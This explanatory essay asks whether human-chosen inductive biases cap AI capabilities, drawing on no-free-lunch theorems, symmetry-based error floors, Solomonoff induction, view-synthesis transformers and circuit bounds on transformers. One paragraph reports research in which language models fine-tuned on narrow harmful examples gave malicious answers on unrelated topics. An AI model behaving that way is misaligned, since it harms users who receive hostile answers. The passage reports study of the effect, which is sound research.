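# Can AI capabilities be bounded by human-supplied inductive biases, and how would one tell?

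## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it gives useful answers on new cases. Many rules can fit the same examples but disagree on new cases, so any learner that generalises must favour some rules over others. Researchers call whatever creates this preference the learner's inductive bias. People supply some of this bias when they design a system. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disputed how much people should supply, how much they can leave to training, and whether the assumptions they build in limit what the system can ever do.

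Given two photographs of a living room and the camera's position for each, a model can produce a picture of the room from a third position, in which the chair overlaps the window by the right amount and the far wall narrows as it should. This task is called novel view synthesis. Many earlier systems used an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene and equations for projecting it onto an image. *LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that has neither and turns patches of the input photographs directly into patches of the new picture. This raises the question of who supplied the knowledge that the room is three-dimensional.

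One answer is that nobody did. Eslami and Rezende (2018), in *Neural scene representation and rendering*, described an earlier network that drew new views "without any prior specification of the laws of perspective, occlusion, or lighting". But along with the photographs, LVSM receives six numbers for every pixel, which fix the line in space along which the camera saw it. Its designers therefore did tell it that pixels are lines of sight through a three-dimensional space, though not what lies along those lines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Less You Depend, The More You Learn* that the camera positions usually come from software that matches points across photographs and works out where each camera stood, using rules of geometry that people wrote. The answer is therefore a mixture, and sorting it out requires some terms.

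### Training, architectures and scores

In training, a computer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, in small steps that reduce its error on the training examples. The formula that scores the error is the objective, or loss, and the rule for taking the steps is the optimiser. Held-out data are examples that researchers keep out of training and use later to test the model. They usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score on them does not show that the model will do well on different kinds of cases. Where the answers are numbers, a common score is R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of the answers' squared deviations from their mean. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0.

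A convolutional network slides a small window of weights over an image and applies the same weights at every position. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with a fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output through its own weight. Mapping a 256-by-256 grid of pixels to another of the same size takes about 4.3 billion weights in a fully connected layer and nine in a convolutional layer with a three-by-three window. The convolutional layer needs so few because it assumes locality and equivariance. Locality means that each output depends only on nearby parts of the input, in space or time. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, or f(Tx) = T f(x). For example, shifting a photograph ten pixels to the left shifts the layer's output ten pixels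 to the left.

A transformer, the design behind LVSM and large language models, drops the assumption of locality. It cuts the input into pieces, such as image patches or fragments of words, and every piece can draw on every other, with strengths computed from their contents. It still carries other assumptions. Its central operation, attention, treats the pieces as an unordered set, a property that *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists as equivariance over permutations. Designers therefore have to add information about position if order matters.

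### Hard biases, soft biases and learned structure

The convolutional window is a hard bias, a constraint that makes some functions impossible for the model whatever the data. No choice of its nine weights lets a pixel in one corner affect the layer's output in the opposite corner. Stacking layers widens the reach, so the constraint on a whole network is weaker than the constraint on one layer. A soft bias is a preference among functions that enough data can overturn. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes how to make this hard bias soft by training a fully connected network with an added penalty in the loss on every weight that a convolutional network would lack and on every difference between weights that it would share. The network can then break locality, but doing so increases the penalty. Wilson also notes that real convolutional networks break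 exact equivariance slightly, through artefacts of sampling an image on a grid, so how strictly a hard bias holds depends on its implementation.

A ceiling is a level of performance that a bias prevents a system from passing, however much data or computation it gets. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives one of the simplest examples, a straight line fitted to data from y = x². If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat and its R² is 0, however many points one collects. If x runs only from 0 to 1, the best line reaches an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94, which many people would take for success. Both cases have a ceiling, but whether anybody notices it depends on where they test. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, makes a similar point with a learner that joins its data points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. It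 can be as accurate as one likes where the data are dense, but far outside them it will never follow a repeating pattern, such as a person's energy over successive days.

Learned structure is a regularity that a model represents and uses because of training, without its design forcing it to. *Geometry-Free View Synthesis* (2021) describes a candidate: a transformer that generates new views without being given any depth information, yet a simple readout can recover a depth map from its internal activity. This shows that the network represents depth, but whether it uses depth is harder to establish. The most ambitious kind of learned structure is a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data, usable for more than the training task.

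### Where people's assumptions get in

LVSM illustrates the places where a human contribution can enter. Its architecture is a transformer that works on patches eight pixels square. Its input format includes the lines of sight. Its objective adds the squared differences in pixel colour to a "perceptual" term that rewards pictures for looking alike. Its optimiser pulls weights towards zero, which mildly favours some solutions over others. Its data for rooms and streets are some 80,000 clips from 10,000 YouTube videos, and somebody decided to treat the frames of each clip as one scene. The camera positions act as labels because they specify the viewpoint of each training picture.

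A human-supplied bias is one that designers put in through the architecture, input format, objective or training procedure. Data and labels differ because they carry assumptions to the model only through examples. Data augmentation blurs this distinction, since engineers choose to add shifted or rotated copies of their images, but that choice reaches the model as data. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) reports a scheme from the literature on "informed machine learning" with four points of entry: the training data, the set of functions the model can express, the learning algorithm, and the final choice of hypothesis. The last is easy to overlook, and it occurs when people train several models, discard the ones that behave badly and publish the one that is left.

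Designers do not always know which biases they are supplying. *The Technology of Outrage* observes that architectures, optimisers and loss functions carry unintended biases as well as intended ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) looks for better biases through changes as small as a different activation function, the simple curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. If an unintended bias happens to suit the world, people caused the success without supplying any knowledge of the world.

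### Three explanations of a success

A model may do well on cases unlike its training examples because its designers built in the necessary assumption. In *NeRF-VAE* (2021), for example, a network produces a description of a volume of space, and the model renders every view from that description using fixed equations for how light passes through the volume. Views from different positions agree because they show the same volume, and they would agree even before training, when the volume held nothing recognisable.

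The model may instead have absorbed the assumption from data or labels that people chose. A network trained on camera positions from geometry software can learn the software's geometry, and its mistakes, even if the network's own design includes no geometry. Or the model may have learned the regularity from raw observations, without anyone supplying it. For example, when a camera moves, near objects shift across the image more than far ones, and a network that predicts images well enough has to reproduce that effect.

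Learned structure can arise in either of these last two ways, so finding it inside a model does not show whether people supplied it. "Nobody supplied it" means that the model's inductive bias did not already contain that structure. The model still needed an inductive bias to learn, since the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does well on every possible problem.

The useful question is how one named assumption, such as that a scene has a single three-dimensional layout, reached the model. A broader definition of human input could cover everything a model does, because people chose every dataset and every architecture. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) argues that those choices carry beliefs which researchers formed from earlier observation, so that science, culture and even biological evolution form one long learning process that ends with the machine. That may well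 be true, but if it counts as an answer, no experiment could ever show otherwise.

### Origin and ceiling are separate questions

The question of origin is where a generalisation came from, and the question of the ceiling is whether a bias limits what more data and computation can achieve. Answering one doesn't settle the other, though people often assume it does. They conclude that a system can never outgrow its designers because they put the generalisation in, or that nothing limits the system because it learned the generalisation on its own.

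The first example is a bias supplied entirely by a human. Wilson considers a polynomial f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J with a large J, and a loss equal to the misfit to the data plus the penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where γ is greater than 1. The penalty rises steeply with the power of x, so the model fits a line when given a handful of points near one. A person chose that preference for simplicity, and it explains the model's success on straight data. But the misfit adds up over examples while the penalty doesn't, so with enough points from a curve, the misfit outweighs the penalty and the model fits a curve, limited only by the polynomial's maximum degree, J.

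LVSM shows the reverse. Even if it learned its geometry from images, its designers made it deterministic, so it gives one fixed output for each input. This matters for parts of the room that no photograph shows. If a hidden patch of wall is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the single answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey that the wall certainly is not. More data would only establish the odds more exactly. Jin and colleagues report that their model fills unseen regions with noisy, flickering patterns, and they suggest combining it with generative methods, which can pick one plausible picture. Picking black or white would look better but would raise the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.5, so a limit on capability always has to be stated for a particular measure.

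Some weaknesses are not bounds set by an inductive bias. The same model blurs the sides of wide pictures, apparently because it trained on square crops, and Jin and colleagues think training on more varied pictures could help. Trailing a rival at a single training budget is also weak evidence of a bound. *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such supposed disadvantage to poor design choices and unequal training budgets.

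### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of a success lead to different expectations once somebody intervenes on the assumption.

| Test | Built in | Absorbed from chosen data or labels | Learned, not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the assumption from the design | Success drops, most of all with little data | Success survives until the data or labels that carry it go too | Success survives both removals, given enough data |
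| Make the assumption false | A hard bias keeps causing the same errors after retraining; a soft one gives way slowly | Errors last as long as the old data or labels do | After retraining, the model follows the new rule |
| Predict outputs from the constraint and the training examples alone | Prediction succeeds | Prediction fails unless it includes what the chosen data or labels added | Prediction fails, because training formed something more |
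| Add data | Early lead, then a plateau if the assumption is inexact | Gains until errors in the labels dominate | Slow start, continuing gains |
| Adapt the model to a new task | Helps where the constraint fits the task | Helps where the old data or labels bear on the task | A world model helps widely; a shortcut hardly helps |

These are tendencies, and each test can mislead in its own way. Removing an assumption often makes a network harder to train, so a drop in performance at one dataset size may disappear with more data. The removal test and the data test should therefore be used together. Wang and colleagues argue that a strong structural assumption helps when data are scarce but restricts the model when they are plentiful. If so, the performance curves with and without the assumption should cross as the dataset grows, which a single training run cannot show. Falsifying the assumption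 is a cleaner test, but only if researchers also retrain the model in the altered world, because a model that fails there without retraining may simply have learned the old world well.

Prediction from the constraint is the strongest evidence for "built in", because the formula gives an output without anyone consulting the trained network. If the formula matches the network's output picture for picture, little remains for learned structure to explain. A poor match is weaker evidence against it, because the formula may have left out some other bias of the design. Adaptation to a new task bears mainly on what kind of structure a model has learned. Two models can predict equally well in training, one by using the underlying rule and the other by using a collection of shortcuts, and perform differently only when the task changes.

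### Why the answers matter

The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If systems generalise mainly because people find the right assumptions, capabilities should advance at the pace of human insight and stall where that insight is wrong. Progress should instead depend on data and computation if training forms most of the structure. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated the arrival of advanced AI largely from computation. In April 2022, *a review of the bio anchors report* objected that current architectures might not scale to general intelligence, and that nobody knew how to specify a searchable space of designs containing one that would. A commenter who disagreed put the reviewer's probability for such an obstacle at about 50 per cent, Cotra's at 10 and their own at 5 or less, and thought the differences were a matter of intuition. Experiments that locate ceilings on capabilities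 could replace some of that intuition with evidence.

The other reason is that inductive bias determines what a system does in situations nobody tested. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* concerns language models that were trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples and then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict this. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reply that one can predict where the effect will appear before the further training starts. They found that the closer a question was to the harmful examples in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the later answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the layer of each network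 with the best correlation, though the correlation held across many layers, and the language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with human raters (0.60). Even so, the finding suggests that the structure a model learned in one round of training acts as an inductive bias in the next, without any designer having specified it.

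## Why learning needs assumptions, and when an assumption becomes a ceiling

Past observations do not settle what comes next. David Hume wrote in 1739 that even after seeing two things constantly occur together, people have "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond" those they have experienced. The passage opens *Limitations*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI. In 1954 Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Even if people may expect past patterns to continue, they still have to decide which patterns. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both patterns fit all the emeralds so far, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

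Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in a 1980 report on the need for biases. He argued that a learner that considers every possible rule and prefers none can never go beyond its examples. An example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, shows why. A learner has to label bowls of oatmeal tasty (1) or not (0), and each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These features make eight kinds of bowl, which can be labelled in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Once the learner has seen six of the eight kinds, four labellings fit what it has seen, and they differ only on the two unseen kinds. The table gives the share of mistakes on those two.

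| Guess | Truth is 0, 0 | Truth is 0, 1 | Truth is 1, 0 | Truth is 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A predictor ends up in one of these four rows however cleverly it uses the six known bowls. The same holds at any size. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs seen, k^(n−m) functions fit the examples, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible answer at any unseen input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions on the numbers 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with remainders taken after division by 19, fits the three examples just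 as well and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, developed this kind of counting into what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible targets on which the first makes fewer mistakes outside the training set as there are on which the second does. This is true even if the first is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method errs least on held-out data, and the second is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that errs most. Wolpert noted an exception for scores such as squared error, where hedging does better than guessing, as with the grey answer for the hidden patch of wall, but this advantage doesn't come from learning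 anything from the examples.

### What the theorem assumes

The average of 50 per cent comes from giving all four completions equal weight. The full theorem treats every labelling of the inputs as equally likely, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label. One coin toss carries no information about another, so the assumption rules out learning from the start. Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, described this in 1995 as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

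Wolpert answered that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert equally had to justify the uniform distribution, and never did. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on that distribution. For any learner that maps data to predictions, the truth could be the opposite of whatever it predicts on the unseen cases. That learner would then be wrong every time, while another that always outputs this particular truth would be right every time. So no such learner does well in every situation where some learner could, and each must have an inductive bias.

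They also point out that many standard algorithms take both data and a model, meaning a class of candidate rules, as input. Least squares, for example, finds the best line or the best parabola, but the user chooses which to fit. Learning theory can then guarantee that, with enough data, the algorithm does about as well as the best rule in the class, but not that the class contains a good rule. In these cases the person who picks the class supplies the assumption.

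### One preference for many problems

If every problem needed its own assumption, AI could advance only as fast as people supplied new ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems have enough in common for a single preference to serve most of them. They measure this shared structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of tosses, since at most one string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

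Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose n examples are given random labels from C classes. A classifier's average log loss on them (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label) is very unlikely to fall more than roughly K ln 2 / n below ln C, the loss of pure guessing, where K is the length of the classifier's program in bits. A classifier can beat chance on random labels only by storing some of them, and a program of fixed length can store only a shrinking share of them as n grows. But in most of the real image and tabular datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tried, trained networks compressed the labels to well below the length that random labels would need, so those labels are far from random.

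Their most striking experiment used tables of data from areas such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column and trained a small convolutional network on the results. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, so the locality built into the network was a false assumption. It predicted well anyway. To explain this, they used a standard bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

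true error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

Here P(h) is the weight that the rule h receives before anyone looks at the data, and it is larger for rules that compress well. The bound came close to the measured error, which is good evidence that a general preference for compressible rules, which untrained networks also show, is enough to explain most of the success. The designers had intended a different bias, which was only an obstacle here.

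Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the finding, but they ask what the complexity is relative to. *Limitations* shows why this matters with an example in which three bits, x, y and z, are recoded as a, b and c. Bit a is 1 if an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 if x and y differ, and c is 1 if y and z differ. The recoding loses no information, and it works the same way in reverse, since y is 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1. A learner is shown the four cases in which x equals z, and the label equals y each time. Because a also equals y in those cases, a learner that prefers short rules in x, y and z will predict y from then on, while one that prefers short rules in a, b and c will predict a. Their predictions disagree on all four remaining cases.

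Goodman's emeralds pose the same problem, because green is as awkward to define in terms of grue as grue is in terms of green. Changing the language alters the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, so enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But Muhlstein proves that for any finite set of observations, any continuation is the simplest in some language. The textbook's practical answer is that people have developed languages and data formats that make simple rules work, such as storing an image as a grid of pixels. The choice of format is therefore one way people's knowledge enters unnoticed.

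### When an assumption becomes a ceiling

Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described how a design choice can make a concept impossible to learn, rather than just less likely to be chosen. If designers fix the language in which a program expresses concepts, a new concept "may be impossible to describe (and therefore to learn)". They proposed letting the program extend its own language.

A small regression problem shows how much error such an impossibility can cause. Suppose the target is y = x² + 0.1x, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the designers allow only even functions, which give the same output for x and −x. The target is x² + 0.1x at x and x² − 0.1x at −x, so the best single output for both is their mean, x², which misses each by 0.1x. The average of (0.1x)² over the interval is 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. No even function has a smaller mean squared error, however much data the model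 is trained on. This puts the ceiling on R² at 0.964.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. A symmetry divides the inputs into orbits, which are sets of inputs that it maps to one another, such as {x, −x}. If a model must give one answer per orbit, its mean squared error is at least the variance of the target within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. A model that is otherwise flexible enough can reach this minimum. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the approach to how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

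For classification, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives the corresponding ceiling on accuracy, which is the average share of the most common label in each orbit. Suppose a network has to give the same answer when a picture of a digit is turned upside down. This is harmless for 0 and 8, but the network can't tell a 6 from a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, and every upside-down 6 is as likely to occur as a 9, the network can't get more than 90 per cent right.

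Whether a wrong assumption causes errors also depends on which inputs occur. If x runs only from 0 to 1, the mirror images never appear in the data, and the even function x² + 0.1|x| fits the target perfectly. Wang and colleagues call this the extrinsic case. The model shows no error until somebody tests it on negative inputs, where it misses by 0.2|x| and its mean squared error is about 0.013, four times the floor.

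A false assumption can be useful when the data are noisy. If each measured y includes random noise with a variance of 1, a model that fits only x² and a constant can have a lower expected error than one that also fits an odd term, wx. Estimating w from n examples gives it a variance of about 3/n, and since the average of x² is 1/3, this adds about 1/n to the expected squared error. Leaving the term out adds 0.0033, so the two errors are equal at about n = 300. With 100 examples, fitting the term adds 0.01 and removes only 0.0033, so the false constraint helps. With 3,000 examples, fitting the term adds only about 0.0003, a tenth of the error the constraint causes.

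The crossing point depends on the size of the mistake. If the odd part of the target were 0.01x, the constraint would help up to about 30,000 examples. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 would conclude, correctly for that amount of data, that the assumption was good. The floor is also hard to detect. In the original problem, even a comparison between the best even function and the exact target would need about 4,800 noisy test cases for the difference in their scores to reach two standard errors. So a comparison that finds no difference between a constrained and an unconstrained model may have used too few test cases.

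### Preferences that data can overturn

A soft bias, by contrast, can be overcome by enough evidence. Suppose a learner starts out giving one hypothesis 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of its rival, or about a millionth, which is a penalty of 20 bits. Suppose also that the penalised hypothesis is better, and that each example favours it by half a bit, meaning it gives the observed outcome about 1.41 times the probability that its rival does. After 40 examples the two have equal weight, and after 60 the penalised hypothesis leads by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. If the learner had started it at a weight of zero, no number of examples could have raised it, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

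The same arithmetic applies to the mirror symmetry. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, each example favours the true curve over the best even function by only about 0.0024 bits on average. A learner with a 20-bit preference for even functions would therefore give it up, but only after around 8,300 examples.

The total loss that such a preference can add is also limited. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose a predictor averages the predictions of many hypotheses, giving hypothesis i a starting weight w(i) and adjusting the weights as data arrive. The probability this mixture assigns to the whole data sequence is a sum that includes w(i) times the probability hypothesis i assigns to it, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log 1/w(i). For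 a weight of 2⁻²⁰, that is 20 bits, however long the sequence, while a hard bias that excludes the truth keeps adding loss with every example.

Two experiments support building flexible models with preferences instead of constraints. Wilson fitted curves of varying complexity with a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree polynomial, and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that rises for higher powers. The penalised version did as well as or better than both of the others at every sample size. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image classifier, which does better on small datasets, with a large transformer, which does better on big ones. They averaged the two outputs and penalised reliance on the transformer, and the combination did well on both kinds of dataset. However, data can overturn a preference only if there is enough of it. If a preference is worth a million bits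 and each example provides half a bit of evidence against it, overturning it takes two million examples, so for anyone with only 10,000 it might as well be a hard constraint.

### Universal induction

If including a hypothesis adds so little to a mixture's loss, one might include them all. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964. His predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, averages over every possible computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If a program 1,000 bits long generates the data, the predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the program from the start, even over an endless sequence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that, for the predictor to succeed, the sequence must be sufficiently longer than the description of the program behind it. Solomonoff induction seems to have no ceiling on what it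 can learn.

But no computer can run it. Sterkenburg traces the obstacle to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the next symbol to be the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. Yet a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor, and a rival with that program would lose nothing. So every learner that can exist has a ceiling on some sequence that follows a rule, and the practical question is whether the world contains anything like that sequence. Sterkenburg adds that limiting the candidates to what computers can generate is itself an assumption about nature.

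Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a full explanation of generalisation still needs universal induction. They first rule out the alternative that learners get their assumptions from experience, because learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. However many problems have been solved, every possible function is still equally compatible with the next one. They picture a vast population of creatures, each born with a random function on the numbers 0 to 18, in a world that kills any creature whose answer differs from its input. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. On the fourth day, given a new input, only one in 19 of them survives, the rate expected by chance. Evolution can improve on chance only if the first population already favoured some functions. The first population on the early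 Earth probably did, since molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones.

The first bias must therefore come from outside the data, and they propose accessibility. They measure a piece of information's accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart needs only the title, while someone with no library needs the whole text. They then give Solomonoff's programs access to everything the observer already has, which they call an information vantage point. This also answers much of the worry about the choice of language, because a short instruction can retrieve any language the observer knows. They prove that a rival can beat the resulting predictor by at most a fixed amount plus whatever information about the data the rival's code contains that the vantage point lacks. A second theorem shows that no short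 program can reliably create such information. By this reasoning, an engineer can give a system everything she knows about its future data but cannot make up more.

The word "requires" in their title is stronger than these theorems justify. A straight line fitted to points that lie near a line predicts new points very well without any universal induction. Ebtekar and colleagues would answer that nothing in the method justifies choosing a line. They are right, but whether people are entitled to trust a bias is a separate question from why a particular system succeeded. They also describe the evidence that modern AI approximates the ideal as preliminary. Part of that evidence is a network that an earlier team, including Hutter, trained on the output of random programs to predict roughly as Solomonoff's method does. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that such data cannot fully explain the network's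 success on new inputs, because the no-free-lunch count applies to those data as well. Actual systems also have limits that the ideal lacks, such as a transformer's fixed amount of computation per input.

### Whether every bias is the researchers' own prior learning

Muhlstein takes the approach that this argument tries to rule out. He models the learning process from evolution to the machine as a chain of learners, each starting with the beliefs the previous one ended with. His example is the choice between fitting y = Ax + b and fitting y = x² + Ax + b. Both have two adjustable numbers and are equally complex by the usual measures. If a researcher picks the line and it works, the success is due to what the researcher already believed about the data.

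This describes much engineering convincingly, but it can't be true of every bias. The chain needs a first learner, and Muhlstein gives that learner a random starting distribution over infinitely many hypotheses. No such distribution can weight them all equally, because equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. The first learner therefore favoured some hypotheses before anyone had observed anything.

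Goldblum and colleagues' tables of flights and clicks are a more practical counterexample. What the designers of convolutional networks had learned about images was false of those tables, yet the networks succeeded through a preference that nobody had built in for that purpose. A defender could fairly say that researchers try many designs and keep the ones that work, so a useful accident becomes part of what the field has learned. But this selection adds little information, because choosing one design out of 100 million conveys at most 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues use the same fact to show that people can choose among that many models with only 20,000 held-out examples and still expect the winner's score to hold up within 3.4 percentage points. Any information a trained network has about flight delays, beyond those few bits and the original design, must have come from data.

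A small assumption can still limit a system permanently. "Use only even functions" takes one line of code, but if the true function isn't even, no amount of data will remove the resulting error. Whether researchers' beliefs limit a system therefore depends on whether they gave the alternatives any probability, not on how much they built in. Muhlstein makes the same distinction between general models, which give every describable hypothesis some probability, and special models, which give some hypotheses none and so can't learn that those hypotheses are true. He classes effectively all current machine-learning models as special.

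## Proofs that an architecture cannot do something, and how far they bind

It is easy to prove that a model restricted to even functions cannot represent functions that aren't even. Similar proofs about real neural networks would settle some arguments about capabilities, but the best-known theorem about networks seems to suggest that they have no such limits. The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. A feedforward network passes each input once through a stack of layers and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of university course notes, proves this theorem and related results, such as that these networks can compute any Boolean function exactly.

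The guarantee covers only a bounded range of inputs. For example, a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units can approximate sin x for x between 0 and 100. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network's output is a curve made of straight segments, with about one unit per bend. Segments of length h miss the sine by at most h²/8, so segments 0.28 long keep the error below 0.01, and about 360 units are enough. Past x = 100, the output is a single straight line.

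The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them from a given set of examples. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Mazzucato, 2024) shows that a feedforward network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region even if its weights stay at random values and training adjusts only the constant that each unit adds to its input (also called a bias, but distinct from an inductive bias). This network and a fully trained one can represent the same functions, but there is no reason to expect them to learn the same function from 1,000 examples.

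### Bounding what an architecture learns

Jennifer Lin, who wrote the 2022 review of Cotra's biological anchors report, objected to treating universal approximation as evidence that deep learning can reach general intelligence. She proposed studying which functions training selects. Researchers would first derive an effective theory of an architecture, an approximate formula for the function it computes after training, given its design, starting weights, training data and learning rule. They would then use the formula to work out which functions training can reach, and show that none of them provides a particular ability.

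For simple feedforward networks, the first step exists. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, work outwards from the random starting weights, in effect expanding the trained network as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σⱼ φⱼ(x) Δwⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ ψⱼₖ(x) Δwⱼ Δwₖ + …

Here f₀ is the untrained network's output, Δwⱼ is how far training moves weight j, φⱼ is the output's sensitivity to that weight, and ψⱼₖ is how much that sensitivity changes as weight k moves. In the infinitely wide networks that earlier theory studied, each weight moves so little that only the first sum matters. Training then amounts to linear regression on features φⱼ that the random starting weights fixed in advance, so the network never learns which features are useful. In real networks, the later terms let the features adapt to the data. Roberts and colleagues find that the ratio of depth to width (0.01 for ten layers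 of 1,000 units) controls how far a network departs from the infinitely wide case.

Lin read this as regression in which the network learns its own features instead of having a person design them, and Roberts endorsed her summary of the book's main results. Lin went further and argued that plain feedforward networks won't scale to general intelligence, because regression is a very limited form of computation at inference time and, among other things, can't use memory. She called the hypothesis she was ruling out "strawmannish", and the leading systems use other architectures.

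A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted Lin's example that a feedforward network trained only on sums below 100 will get 99 + 1 wrong, because no training example needed a third digit, but asked what this ruled out. The commenter argued that a linear model that can use any features is extremely flexible, that other training might supply what was missing, and that nothing in the argument obviously carried over to networks with memory or to transformers. Lin agreed that it didn't carry over. She replied that she had only wanted to show that universal approximation is no evidence that deep learning will reach general intelligence, and to illustrate how one might argue against other architectures if somebody derived effective theories for them. When a critic said the disagreement came down to intuition, she answered that this was her point, and that she wanted more work on estimating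 how much current designs are missing. The addition example supports the commenter, because the failure comes from the training data rather than the architecture, and including three-digit sums would remove its cause.

Theory has moved on since then. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how it is scaled. If N units contribute to the output with a factor of 1/√N, the weights barely move during training and the features stay fixed. With a factor of 1/N, the weights move substantially and the features change. For some years this second theory covered only two-layer networks, until Greg Yang's work on "Tensor Programs" helped extend it to deeper ones. More recently, Simon and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse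 statistics of training. *Quick Paper Review*, a response, describes pessimism about such theory almost everywhere, even among researchers who used to work on it. Predicting coarse statistics would not by itself prove that a trained transformer lacks a particular ability.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A firmer kind of bound limits what an architecture can compute no matter how it is trained, because it holds for all possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ if they answer immediately after reading their input.

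TC⁰ is defined by circuits, which are simple gates wired together without loops. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Longer inputs can therefore use more gates in parallel, but the maximum number of sequential steps stays the same. Such circuits can still solve many problems, including adding or multiplying a long list of whole numbers.

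The proof turns each transformer layer into part of a circuit. Attention takes weighted averages over all n positions, and threshold gates can add n short numbers in a fixed number of steps, however large n is. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input's length, neither does the depth of the whole circuit.

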